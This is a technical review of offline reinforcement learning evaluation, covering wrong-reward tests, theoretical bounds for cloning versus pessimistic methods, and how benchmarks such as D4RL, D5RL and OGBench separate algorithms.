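Pessimism keeps a policy within the data only if leaving is valued lower than staying. Suppose every reward is zero, γ is 0.99, and the algorithm assigns a value of −100 to leaving the data. Falling after 10 steps is then worth −100 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −90, while staying within the data forever is worth 0. If the negated reward is instead −0.5 at every step, staying forever is worth −0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = −50 and falling after 10 steps is worth about −95, so staying up is still better. But if the algorithm had assigned only −40 to leaving the data, the best plan would be to fall immediately.

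Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the given reward without ever leaving the data's support. They prove that such an algorithm learns a near-optimal policy if the reward is correct or if the data have a "positive bias", meaning that policies that solve this constrained problem for the wrong rewards also do well on the true reward.

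Cloning doesn't account for what follows an action, so it copies the actions that preceded falls as often as they occur in the data. Li and colleagues built a small grid world in which the goal was to reach a key and touching lava ended the episode early. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while cloning failed.

A policy can survive the whole episode and still score low. The hopper's replay data come from many versions of a policy, so they contain several ways to stay upright. Trained on these data with the negated reward, PSPI kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps but scored 31.0, compared with 101.4 with the true reward. The hopper earns 1 per step for being upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A hopper that stood still for 1,000 steps without effort would score about 31, so these policies had probably learned to stand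 still.

Expert data have a positive bias for a different reason. If a near-perfect policy produced all the data, an agent can stay within the data only by acting like that policy. On the half-cheetah's expert data, where episode length carries no information about performance, ATAC scored 94.0 with the true reward and between 92.4 and 93.1 with the wrong rewards.

The robot-arm tasks show how easily a designer can introduce such a bias. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 episodes of a scripted policy and 100 of the same policy with added noise. They ended an episode when the arm succeeded and let failures run to a limit of 500 steps. The algorithms treat success as a state in which the arm can stay forever, so they count a successful episode as longer than any failure. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of episodes with the true reward and 92% with the negated one,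 while cloning succeeded in 58%. The original software does not signal success, so every episode would last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues expect no such bias in general.

Two choices by Li and colleagues complicate the comparison. First, they tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, choosing the setting with the best true score. This gave the wrong-reward policies some indirect help from the true reward, though only through a choice among at most four settings. Second, the researchers deleted recorded falls from the hopper and walker data when training on wrong rewards, because a recorded fall would place falling inside the support.

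On the walker's medium data, CQL's score fell from 81.4 to 2.0 with zero reward, and to 2.1 in a control run that kept the true reward but deleted the falls. The missing falls are therefore enough to explain the drop, which need not reflect sensitivity to reward. ATAC's score hardly changed in the same control, from 86.8 to 86.4, so its results are more trustworthy than CQL's.

### A score for the bias in a dataset

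Li and colleagues turn the wrong-reward test into a number. J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and J_worst is the lowest true return among the policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards:

bias score = J* / (J* − J_worst)

If J* is 100 and the worst wrong-reward policy earns 90, the score is 100 / 10 = 10. If the worst policy earns 20, the score is 100 / 80 = 1.25. When the worst policy reaches J*, the score is infinite, as it was for ATAC on the expert data for the hopper and the walker. With J* set to 100, the normalized scores in the table above give about 11.8 for the hopper's medium data, 3.7 for the walker's and 1.7 for the half-cheetah's.

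The score depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. A weakly pessimistic algorithm can't exploit a dataset bias that a more pessimistic one would. Decision Transformer, by contrast, barely responds to the reward, so it scored 43.0 on the medium half-cheetah data with each of the four rewards.

A low bias score also doesn't prove that the reward was useful. On random hopper data, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and between 18.4 and 30.5 with the wrong ones. The true reward produced the worst of the four policies, but the bias score is only about 1.2 because all four are far from the optimum. Shin and colleagues' drop would show this because it compares the wrong-reward score with the true-reward score instead of with the optimum, so it makes sense to report both measures.

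Li and colleagues recommend routinely training offline RL algorithms with wrong rewards to test whether a high score comes from maximizing the return or merely from staying within favorable data.

### When offline RL should beat cloning

If offline RL and cloning tie, it helps to know whether theory predicts a difference at all. Kumar and colleagues compare the two with bounds on the shortfall, which is how much less the learned policy earns on average than the optimal one. They assume that no episode can earn more than 1, as in tasks that end in success or failure. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

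cloning: (C* − 1)H / 2 + SH / N

pessimistic offline RL: √(C*SH / N) + C*SH / N

S is the number of states, N is the number of recorded steps, and H = 1 / (1 − γ) is the effective horizon. C* measures how well the data cover the optimal policy's behavior. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the optimal policy produced the data, C* is 1.

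The first term for cloning doesn't depend on N, so more data can't reduce it. With H = 100 and C* = 1.01, that term equals 0.5, half of the highest possible return. Both terms for offline RL shrink as the dataset grows.

On purely optimal data, cloning has the better bound whenever SH / N is below 1, because its first term vanishes and leaves SH / N, which is then smaller than offline RL's √(SH / N). Kumar and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about SH / N in this case. All of the shortfall comes from states missing from the data, where every method has to guess. In the worst case, then, offline RL has no advantage over cloning on perfect expert data, and one should expect the two to tie.

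Real tasks are often easier than the worst case. Kumar and colleagues describe two conditions under which offline RL can outperform behavioral cloning even with expert or near-expert data. One is that test episodes start from different states than the recorded episodes. The other is that only a few states are "critical", meaning that few actions are acceptable there.

A robot crossing a wide room can head in many directions and still reach the door, but it has to steer precisely through the doorway. Formally, a state is non-critical if a large set of actions have values within ε/H of the best action's, for some small ε, while the rest are clearly worse. In the room, offline RL can use the reward to find any of the acceptable actions, whereas cloning has to reproduce the expert's particular choices even though other actions would also work. In the doorway, the two methods do equally well.

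Offline RL can do better than cloning if every policy spends at most 1/H of its time in critical states, or about one step per effective horizon. The proof covers one algorithm in a simplified setting where the data contain every state and action often enough. The advantage disappears if every state is critical, as on a cliffside path where any wrong step is fatal.

Noisy data favor offline RL more strongly. If the data sufficiently cover the states and actions that the optimal policy uses, the bound for offline RL grows with √H, whereas the bound for cloning grows with H even on expert data. Episodes in which the agent strays and then recovers contain information about recovery that a perfect demonstration lacks.

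The experiments with simulated robot arms agree. Kumar and colleagues gave cloning expert data and gave CQL the same amount of data from a noisy expert:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object, open a drawer, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

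CQL's lead on expert data depended on tuning. Before tuning, it scored 22.8%, 20.0% and 12.3% on the same three tasks, tying with cloning or doing worse. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without extra runs in the simulator, using only signs visible during offline training, such as implausibly low value estimates. A tie between an untuned algorithm and cloning is therefore weak evidence that the task can't separate them. An algorithm's lead over untuned cloning is likewise weak evidence that the task can separate them, since carefully tuned cloning was a strong competitor in Omi and colleagues' 160,000 training runs.

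Cloning only the best episodes lowers C* but leaves less data to train on, and its bound still grows with H. More importantly, it can't combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another. Offline RL can, because it values each step by what could follow, not only by what did follow in that episode.

### Coverage and quality

The theory refers to an optimal policy that nobody knows in practice. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer et al., 2021) proposes two measures that a researcher can calculate from a dataset and a few reference datasets. Trajectory quality is the average normalized score of the recorded episodes, where the expert scores 1. Coverage is the number of different state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. That reference is the full record of an online algorithm's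 training, which tends to be varied.

They produced 150 datasets from six small environments, using random policies, experts, noisy experts, mixtures and training records. They then trained nine algorithms on each dataset with five seeds, 6,750 runs in all. Three patterns stood out:

- Cloning did well only when quality was high, and then it kept up with the best offline RL algorithms.
- Variants of deep Q-learning, an online method with nothing to keep it near the data, needed high coverage.
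- Algorithms that stay close to the behavior policy, such as BCQ and CQL, did well with high quality, high coverage or moderate amounts of both.

A dataset's quality and coverage help predict which algorithms will tie. Expert data have high quality but low coverage, so behavior cloning and CQL will probably tie on them, while deep Q-learning scores lower. Data with low quality and high coverage should separate behavior cloning from the others. The training records had high coverage and fairly high quality, and most algorithms did well on them, which makes ties near the top more likely.

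The environments were all deterministic, and the main experiments used only discrete actions. Schweighofer and colleagues also scored each run by its best checkpoint, which gives optimistic scores. The patterns are a guide to what to expect, but they can't replace a test on the dataset in question.

According to Li and colleagues, broad data coverage allows a better policy if the reward is right, but it also leaves more ways to survive, so a wrong reward does more damage. This sensitivity to the reward is a risk when deploying a policy trained on a doubtful reward, but it is useful in a benchmark because algorithms that use the reward well can score higher than the others.

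### Working through a tie

The following checks narrow down the cause of a tie. The first three are cheap, and the fourth requires training every tied algorithm again.

1. **Run a random policy.** If the tied policies score no better than it does, the task is at its floor for them. If the random policy itself is near the best known score, as with the 78% survival in the sepsis simulator, the whole scale is narrow. If only the trained policies are near the top, suspect a ceiling.
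2. **Run cloning.** If cloning ties with the offline RL algorithms, compare its score with the average return in the data. When both are high, imitation is enough. When both are low, the algorithms have failed to improve on the data, perhaps for lack of coverage or tuning.
3. **Clone the best episodes.** If cloning the top tenth by return catches up with offline RL where plain cloning didn't, the reward was useful only for picking out good episodes. The dataset then gives no evidence about an algorithm's ability to combine parts of different episodes.
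4. **Train on wrong rewards.** Use zero, random and negated rewards, and choose the settings without looking at the true score. Treat recorded falls and other endings the same way with every reward. If the scores hardly change although cloning scores much lower, the data are steering cautious algorithms to good behavior.
5. **Run more episodes.** The sample-size formula gives the number needed to detect the smallest gap that would matter. A comparison of algorithms also needs more seeds. If the margin of error shrinks and the gap stays near zero, the policies are equally good on average, but they may still differ from one starting condition to another.
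6. **Try harder variants.** New starting states, longer episodes or noisier data can expose a difference that the original task hid. If two policies still tie on every variant that resembles their intended use, treat them as equally good and choose between them on other grounds, such as computing cost.

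## How are tasks and datasets built so that methods score differently?

A harder task keeps methods from all scoring near the maximum, but it separates them only if some handle it better than others. Designers therefore build tasks or datasets that require an ability some algorithms have and others lack. D4RL was the first large suite to do this for offline RL, and D5RL and OGBench were both responses to its limits.

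### D4RL: data with the flaws of real records

Before 2020, researchers mostly tested offline algorithms on data left over from the training of online ones. On those data, simple baselines scored about as well as newly proposed methods. Fu and colleagues looked for properties that real records have and that they expected to cause trouble:

- **Narrow data.** A script or a skilled person repeats much the same actions, so the record contains little about the alternatives.
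- **Undirected data.** The recorded agent was pursuing other goals than the one in the test, as in the mazes.
- **Human data.** The simulated hand has datasets of only 25 demonstrations per task, by people whose behavior a policy network may be unable to reproduce.
- **Sparse reward.** In the ant mazes, a four-legged robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. The algorithm has to work out which of several hundred earlier actions deserve the credit.

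The kitchen datasets share a task but differ in their data. A robot arm has to bring several objects, such as a kettle and a microwave door, into a required arrangement. In the "complete" dataset, every demonstration does the whole task in order. In the "partial" dataset, only some episodes do. In the "mixed" dataset, none do, so a policy must combine parts of different episodes to complete the task.

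At first the design worked. Most algorithms performed well with data from trained policies, while their scores differed more on the maze, kitchen and driving tasks.

Later algorithms closed many of these gaps. *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (2022) gradually fed offline datasets to algorithms and found that most reached about 90% of their final performance with less than half of the data. Either the rest was redundant or the algorithms couldn't use it, and the paper called for harder benchmarks. *D5RL* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) described the D4RL tasks as increasingly saturated.

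Only some D4RL tasks can still rank the leading methods. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) lists the D4RL scores of nine algorithms. On the smallest ant maze, six of the nine score 95 or more. On the task of moving a ball with the hand, learned from human demonstrations, all nine are at the floor, with scores between −0.1 and 0.3. On the task of turning a pen, also learned from human demonstrations, scores range from 44.7 to 114.9. D4RL remains the standard suite for offline continuous control, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so many published averages still include tasks that can't rank the leading methods.

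### D5RL: more realism, and another tie

Rafailov and colleagues gave saturation as one reason for building a successor to D4RL. They also objected that D4RL's locomotion data still came largely from training runs, that its mazes offered little variety and that its walking robots were not modeled on real ones. Most of its policies read exact positions and speeds from the simulator, which a policy on a real robot can't do. D4RL also did not test how well offline training prepares a policy for further training online, a common use of offline training.

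D5RL simulates three real robots, a four-legged walker and two arms. The arms' policies work from camera images, and some tasks vary the objects, lighting, textures and camera angles. The data include 20 hours of new recordings of people controlling an arm remotely, and the output of imperfect scripts. One walking task requires a speed of 0.7 meters per second, but its data come from training at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0.

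The algorithms did well on the walking tasks, but none of them reliably beat simple behavioral cloning on the more realistic robot arm tasks. This result helps people choose between offline RL and imitation. However, if neither of two offline RL algorithms improves on imitation in a task, their scores on it are little help in deciding which of the two is better.

### Stitching, and why cloning fails at it

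Stitching means combining parts of different episodes into behavior that no single episode contains. All three suites test it because it is the clearest example of something offline RL can do that cloning can't.

Suppose a maze has four places, A, B, C and D, joined at a crossing X. Half of the recorded episodes go from A through X to B, and the other half go from D through X to C. In the test, the policy must go from A to C, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching C.

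- **Plain cloning** copies what the data show at X, so it turns toward B half of the time. If a route had eight such crossings and no way back after a wrong turn, it would succeed once in 256 attempts.
- **Cloning the best episodes** keeps only the trips from D to C. They contain no action at A, so the policy has to guess there.
- **Goal-conditioned cloning** also receives the destination as an input. It has seen how to turn toward C at X, but it has never seen anyone at A who was heading for C.

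An algorithm that learns values doesn't need a complete trip from A to C in the data. With γ = 0.9 and one step per leg, the Q update gives the turn from X to C a value of 1. The step from A to X then gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although no episode that began at A earned a reward. Both actions are in the data, so even a pessimistic algorithm can choose them.

Every recorded trip in this example could be the shortest route to its own destination, so better demonstrators would not remove the need for goal stitching. For this reason, Park and colleagues distinguish goal stitching from ordinary stitching, which makes up for poor demonstrations.

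Some value-based methods fail at stitching too. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) describes a 4 × 4 grid with two recorded paths. Both paths are poor, but their good parts combine to form the best route. An algorithm that updates values over three recorded steps at a time undervalues the crucial first move of that route, because the recorded path containing the move runs into a penalty within those three steps.

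### OGBench: one ability at a time

Many of OGBench's goal-reaching tasks come in several versions, so that comparing two versions isolates one ability:

- **Stitching.** In the "navigate" data for the mazes, a noisy expert makes long trips to random goals. In the "stitch" data no trip is longer than four cells, and a distant goal can require up to eight of them.
- **Long horizons.** The mazes grow from medium to giant, where a humanoid robot needs up to 3,000 steps. D4RL's longest ant maze takes about 400.
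- **Chance.** The "teleport" maze is as large as the "large" one but contains black holes that send the robot to one of three exits at random. One exit is a dead end, so a method that learns from lucky outcomes will overrate the black holes.
- **High-dimensional input.** Many tasks also exist with images of 64 × 64 pixels in place of exact positions.

The manipulation tasks also range in difficulty. A robot arm rearranges one to four cubes, or solves a puzzle on a grid of buttons, from 3 × 3 to 4 × 6, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbors.

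Park and colleagues tested six methods, five of which appear below. GCIQL is a goal-conditioned version of IQL. QRL learns a kind of distance between states, and CRL learns which goals the recorded behavior tends to reach. HIQL has two levels, one that picks a nearby subgoal and another that picks actions to reach it. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over the five goals and eight seeds (four for images).

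| Task | Cloning | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, navigate data | 24 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, teleport maze, navigate data | 26 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Ant, large maze, images, navigate data | 4 | 4 | 0 | 84 | 53 |
| Ant, large maze, images, stitch data | 24 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 28 |
| Point, giant maze, stitch data | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| One cube | 6 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
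| One cube, images | 5 | 30 | 41 | 31 | 89 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 2 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

Each of the five methods other than cloning has the top score somewhere in the benchmark. Teleporters lower HIQL's score by 49 points and CRL's by only 30, which puts CRL ahead. HIQL estimates the value of states but not of actions, and Park and colleagues explain that such methods are too optimistic when outcomes depend on chance. In the image-based maze, switching to stitch data moves HIQL ahead of CRL, because the recorded behavior that CRL learns from covers only short distances. Across all six methods, the rankings on the large ant maze and the 3 × 3 puzzle are practically unrelated (Kendall's tau = 0.07).

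In the image-based maze, cloning did better on stitch data than on navigate data, which the crossing example would not predict. In the medium version, its success rate was 11% on navigate data and 67% on stitch data. Neural networks can sometimes generalize to start-goal pairs that never occurred together in an episode, and this may be enough over short distances. In the giant maze, cloning scored 0 on both kinds of data.

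The number of goals may also affect how methods rank. On D4RL's large ant maze, which has a single goal, GCIQL scored 64 on one dataset and QRL scored 37. On OGBench's maze with the same layout and five goals, GCIQL scored 34 and QRL scored 75. Park and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of goals, but the training data differ too.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods and also reports large reversals between tasks. The method labeled FBC leads in a large point maze, where it succeeds in 71% of episodes, but it succeeds in 22% on one of the single-cube tasks. The method labeled MC goes from 4% in the maze to 98% on the same cube task.

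### The 20–30% rule and its possible bias

As a rule of thumb, Park and colleagues aimed for each type of task to include at least one on which the best current method succeeds 20–30% of the time. Some success shows that the data contain enough information to solve the task, and the low rate leaves room for better methods.

They followed the rule loosely. In their main results table, five of the eight environment types have a task whose best score is in that range. In Powderworld, a drawing task, the best score drops from 50% on the medium version to 4% on the hard one.

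A task that follows the rule may also separate only the leader from the rest. On stitch data for the humanoid in the large maze, HIQL succeeds in 28% of episodes and the other five methods in 0% to 6%. Such a task is better suited to measuring future progress than to ranking weaker methods, which requires the easier versions.

The rule also measures difficulty by how one year's methods perform, which could bias the suite against the leading method. If designers keep the tasks on which that method scores 25% and drop those on which it scores 90%, the suite over-represents its weaknesses. A new method with different weaknesses then looks better than it would on an arbitrary set of tasks.

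The tasks could also be biased toward familiar methods. Designers can only use the methods they have to confirm that a task is solvable and reveals differences between methods, so an ability that all six methods lack might go untested. Three of OGBench's four authors, Park, Eysenbach and Levine, also co-wrote the paper that introduced HIQL, the strongest method overall.

Several things limit this problem. The rule applies to one task per type, and the others range from easy to unsolved. Park and colleagues gave each method a similar amount of tuning, and in their own table HIQL scores 83 points below the best method on the 3 × 3 puzzle. Comparisons among later methods are also less affected, because nobody could have adjusted the tasks to algorithms that did not yet exist.

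Another solution is to make difficulty adjustable. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered the same floors and ceilings in a different problem, the evaluation of AI agents that invent learning algorithms. Their program generates tasks from a short configuration file, so researchers can make them harder as agents improve. OGBench's data-generation scripts allow something similar, but scores from papers that use different settings would no longer be comparable.

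### Synthetic or human data

Such scripts work only for synthetic data. Park and colleagues chose synthetic data because a fixed set of human recordings can't be adjusted and does not always give clear signals about algorithms. In one experiment, they varied the random noise added to a scripted expert's actions while it moved a single cube. Policies trained on suitably noisy data succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 6% for policies trained on noiseless data. Noise spreads the data over more states. A human demonstrator could not repeat thousands of episodes while varying only the amount of noise.

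Rafailov and colleagues recorded people for part of their suite because human data mix styles and skill levels in a way that scripted data don't. Cloning was competitive with other methods on their realistic tasks. A large lead over cloning on OGBench is therefore weak evidence that a method would beat cloning on human recordings. But when two methods score differently, OGBench makes it much easier to find out why.

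### Where OGBench stands now

Many recent papers use OGBench for ordinary offline RL. They turn each dataset into five single-task problems by fixing one of the five goals at a time and labeling the data with a reward for progress toward it, as *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) points out that the recorded agents were not pursuing that goal, so a cloned policy learns general behavior rather than how to solve the task. Recent comparisons share 50 of these tasks, five in each of ten categories, on which cloning averages 2.8.

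ReBRAC-v2, from August 2026, averages 74.8, while the next best of the eight methods that Tarasov and Katzschmann compared with it averages 52.3. ReBRAC-v2 has a conventional design, in which one network outputs actions, others estimate their value, and a penalty keeps the actions close to the recorded ones. Tarasov and Katzschmann modernized nearly every component. ReBRAC-v2 also leads on the 40 tasks that they did not use for any tuning, at 74.1 against 54.2. The size of its lead is less certain, because FAC, the method of *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), averages 50.2 in their rerun but 60.3 in its originally published scores.

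*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best policy is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. Several robot-manipulation benchmarks that were hard when they came out reached that point within 7 to 21 months. ReBRAC-v2 succeeds at least half the time on 38 of the common 50 tasks, or 76%, so the set is not saturated by that standard. Some categories are saturated, such as the 3 × 3 puzzle, where ReBRAC-v2 averages 99.6 and FAC 98.8.

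Tarasov and Katzschmann then ran ReBRAC-v2 on the other 185 single-task problems in the original suite that don't use images. It averaged 40.6 there, which brings its average over all 235 down to 47.9. Much of the difficulty comes from the stitch data:

| Robot and maze | Navigate data (common 50) | Stitch data (additional) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large | 97.8 | 25.5 |
| Ant, giant | 75.0 | 2.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 87.0 | 91.4 |
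| Humanoid, large | 72.2 | 17.7 |
| Ant with a ball, open arena | 67.4 | 0.2 |

The common 50 tasks include no stitch datasets, teleporters or images. Results on these tasks alone can show that a method is good at long horizons and manipulation, but they leave out much of what Park and colleagues built the suite to test, so they can't support a claim that the method is best on OGBench as a whole. ReBRAC-v2 has a low average on the additional tasks, but that doesn't show it loses its lead there, because none of the methods it was compared with has results for the full suite.

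Many of the additional tasks would not help to rank methods like ReBRAC-v2, which averages 2% or less on ten of the 37 additional datasets and 95% or more on seven. But other methods may succeed where ReBRAC-v2 fails. On the stitch data for the large and giant point mazes, ReBRAC-v2 fails in every episode, whereas QRL reached 84% and 50% in Park and colleagues' goal-conditioned tests. Policies are trained differently in the two versions of the task, but the data evidently contain enough to solve both mazes.

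Something similar happens within the common 50 tasks. On those with two cubes, ReBRAC-v2 averages only 8.3, while GFP, the method of *Guided Flow Policy* (2025), averages 40.1. A newer method, from *Retimed Bellman Flows* (September 2026), scores 97, 82, 93 and 25 on the first four two-cube tasks, compared with 6.4, 16.0, 7.2 and 2.0 for ReBRAC-v2. The newer method's scores are biased upward because they use each seed's best checkpoint, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

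Papers since August still use subsets, and not always the same one. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose 25 OGBench tasks, with a much larger dataset of 100 million steps for the humanoid in the giant maze. Compute is one likely reason for using subsets, since running all 235 tasks with five seeds takes 1,175 training runs per method, before any tuning. Adding the five stitch datasets in the table above to the common 50 tasks would take only 125 more runs.

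## Does a larger state space separate policies better?

Whether a larger state space separates policies better depends on the task. Extra variables change what a learner can get out of a fixed dataset. They can separate methods that were tied near the maximum score, but they can also make a task so hard that every method scores near the minimum. The hardest mazes in OGBench also have the most complicated robot, but this doesn't show that a larger state space separates policies better in general.

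### How quickly the data thin out

Suppose a dataset holds 200,000 transitions, the policy can choose among 8 actions, and each state consists of yes-or-no variables. Every added variable doubles the number of states.

| Binary variables | States | State-action pairs | Transitions per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 24.4 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 262,144 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8,388,608 | 0.024 |

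Dividing each variable into more levels makes the number of state-action pairs grow faster. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot with six variables, such as position, speed and battery level. With 20 levels per variable and 5 actions, there are 320 million pairs, before adding any camera image.

With 10 binary variables, a method can use a table to record the average reward and the frequency of each next state for every state-action pair, then compute the best policy for this estimated model. Jiang and Xie (2025) call this certainty equivalence in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. The estimates are rough, since a 50% probability estimated from 24 samples has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. But two methods that both solve the estimated model will compute the same policy, with the same mistakes, so no test can separate them.

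With 20 variables, at least 97.6% of the state-action pairs are missing from the data. A state that does appear usually appears once, with one of the eight actions, so the method has to guess the values of the other seven. A table can only use its starting values. A neural network estimates the missing values from states it represents similarly, and networks with different training objectives may produce different estimates. A method's score therefore depends largely on how it generalizes.

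The table assumes that the data are spread evenly, which they rarely are. Jiang and Xie's analysis depends instead on whether the data cover the states and actions that the policy in question visits, and on how rich the learner's family of functions is. It is often not enough for the family to contain the true values. A common stronger condition, Bellman completeness, requires that applying the Q update to any function in the family gives another function in the family. With coverage and a condition this strong, the number of states need not appear in the guarantee. *A Tutorial* (2025) reports that without any assumption about coverage, the amount of data needed depends on the number of states, even if the family of functions is well chosen. A very large state space can therefore be harmless if the data cover the states and actions that a good policy visits.

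### Variables that add no decisions

A task's nominal dimension, the number of variables in the observation, can differ greatly from its effective dimension, the number of variables a learner needs to predict what happens next and choose good actions.

Adding variables makes the problem itself larger only if they change which action is best. For example, adding 10 binary variables to the problem with 10 raises the number of possible states from 1,024 to about a million. If the new variables are copies of the old ones, only 1,024 of those states ever occur, and the data still contain 24 transitions per state-action pair. If the new variables are coin flips that affect nothing, all of the states can occur and a table with an entry for each pair is nearly empty, but a method that learns to ignore the coin flips again has 24 transitions per pair.

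Theory reflects the difference. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) studies problems in which only s of the available features matter. With clean data, its bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one grows with

H² √(κs) / N^(1/4)

where H is the horizon, N the number of samples and κ a measure of coverage. The total number of features does not appear, apart from any logarithmic factors that the notation hides. Doubling the number of relevant features calls for four times as much data to keep the bound where it was. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) describes a case where size does separate methods. A process runs through K stages, each with its own features. A learner that merges them all into one long vector faces a dimension that grows with K, while one that treats each stage separately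 faces a constant dimension, so its advantage grows with every added stage.

The number of consequential decisions is also distinct from the size of the state space. If every action in a state leads to the same return, no policy can gain an advantage there, however many variables describe the state. OGBench's button puzzles show how loosely the number of consequential decisions is related to the size of the state space. These are success rates in percent. GCIVL is related to GCIQL but estimates the value of states, not actions.

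| Grid | Button patterns | Most presses needed | GCIQL | GCIVL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 9 | 95 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 7 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 × 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 × 6 | 16,777,216 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 3 |

The 4 × 4 puzzle needs fewer presses than the 3 × 3 one because most of its patterns are unreachable from any given start, leaving only 4,096. Yet GCIQL's success rate fell from 95% on the 3 × 3 puzzle to 26% on the 4 × 4, although both datasets had a million steps. Thinner coverage of the larger puzzle may explain the drop. The longest puzzle task takes about 800 steps for 24 presses, or 33 steps per press, so a million steps contain roughly 30,000 presses. That is about 6.5 presses for each combination of pattern and button on the 3 × 3 puzzle and at most 0.5 on the 4 × 4.

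The larger puzzles are harder, but they separate these methods less. GCIQL's lead over the runner-up shrinks from 83 points to 13, then 7, then 2.

### Simple policies for complicated robots

Around 2017, researchers considered the simulated humanoid one of the hardest control problems reinforcement learning could solve, and they usually trained multi-layer neural networks for it. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey et al., 2017) instead tested linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the observed variables. The linear policy for the humanoid scored 6,440, compared with 6,482 for a published neural network.

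In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) also simplified the training. Their method runs the policy with its weights nudged in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and moves the weights toward whichever earned more. Some of their linear policies earned over 11,500 on the humanoid, the highest reward published at the time. They also pointed out that the humanoid gets 5 points per step for not falling, so it can earn almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps.

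The size of a robot's state space poorly predicted how well the robot would separate simple from complex policies. On the half-cheetah, a much simpler robot, random search scored 5,024 after ten million steps, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an online algorithm that trains neural networks, scored about 11,500.

Both papers concern online learning and use old methods, but an experiment by Rajeswaran and colleagues bears on how to build a test. The standard tasks started the walker upright and close to its normal gait, and the trained policies fell over after a small push and could not get up. When some episodes began with the walker lying on the ground, richer policies did better than the linear policy, which could get up and move forward but did not learn to walk as efficiently. The robot had no new parts or sensors, but the researchers had also changed the reward and some of the physics,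 so the starting states may not explain the whole difference.

### Adding variables and nothing else

Benchmark suites tend to change several things along with the number of variables. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) changed only the number of variables, by appending 6, 50 or 100 irrelevant ones to the observations in simulated control tasks while keeping the true state, reward, actions and physics the same. Their experiments used online learning, so they show how extra variables affect training but not the effect of missing data.

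With 6 irrelevant variables added, SAC did about as well on the walker as it did on clean observations. With 100, its average return dropped from 785 to 414. The damage depended more on the ratio of irrelevant to real variables than on the number of irrelevant ones. SAC tolerated 50 irrelevant variables on the walker, which has 24 real ones. On a two-jointed arm with 6 real variables, adding 50 irrelevant ones cut its return from 925 to 12.

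They also trained TD3, another online algorithm, on two of the robots. These are average returns over five seeds, with standard deviations:

| Robot | Irrelevant variables | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0 | 785 ± 128 | 781 ± 116 |
| Walker | 100 | 414 ± 144 | 142 ± 131 |
| Cheetah | 0 | 472 ± 35 | 425 ± 24 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 63 ± 12 | 67 ± 12 |

On the walker, the two algorithms tied without the irrelevant variables but differed by 272 points with them, about three times the standard error of the gap. On the cheetah, adding the irrelevant variables eliminated a gap of 47 points, about 2.5 standard errors, because both algorithms then scored near the minimum.

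Even the gap on the walker is useful mainly to people whose sensors produce clutter, because it shows that SAC copes better with clutter. It is weak evidence of which algorithm would control a walker better from clean measurements, where the two had tied.

Liu and colleagues restored most of the lost performance with a filter that takes random actions and keeps only the variables that respond. An offline learner cannot run that experiment, so it has to estimate relevance from correlations in the recorded data, and filters of that type often did worse than no filter. With 100 irrelevant variables on the walker, choosing variables by their statistical dependence on the actions gave a return of 87.

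### Point, ant and humanoid

OGBench comes closer to a controlled comparison for offline learning. It places a point with 2 state variables, a four-legged ant with 29 and a humanoid with 69 in mazes with the same layouts. The success rates below are percentages for the long trips in the "navigate" data.

| Maze and body | Cloning | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, point | 9 | 53 | 82 | 29 | 79 |
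| Medium, ant | 29 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Medium, humanoid | 8 | 27 | 21 | 60 | 89 |
| Giant, point | 1 | 0 | 68 | 27 | 46 |
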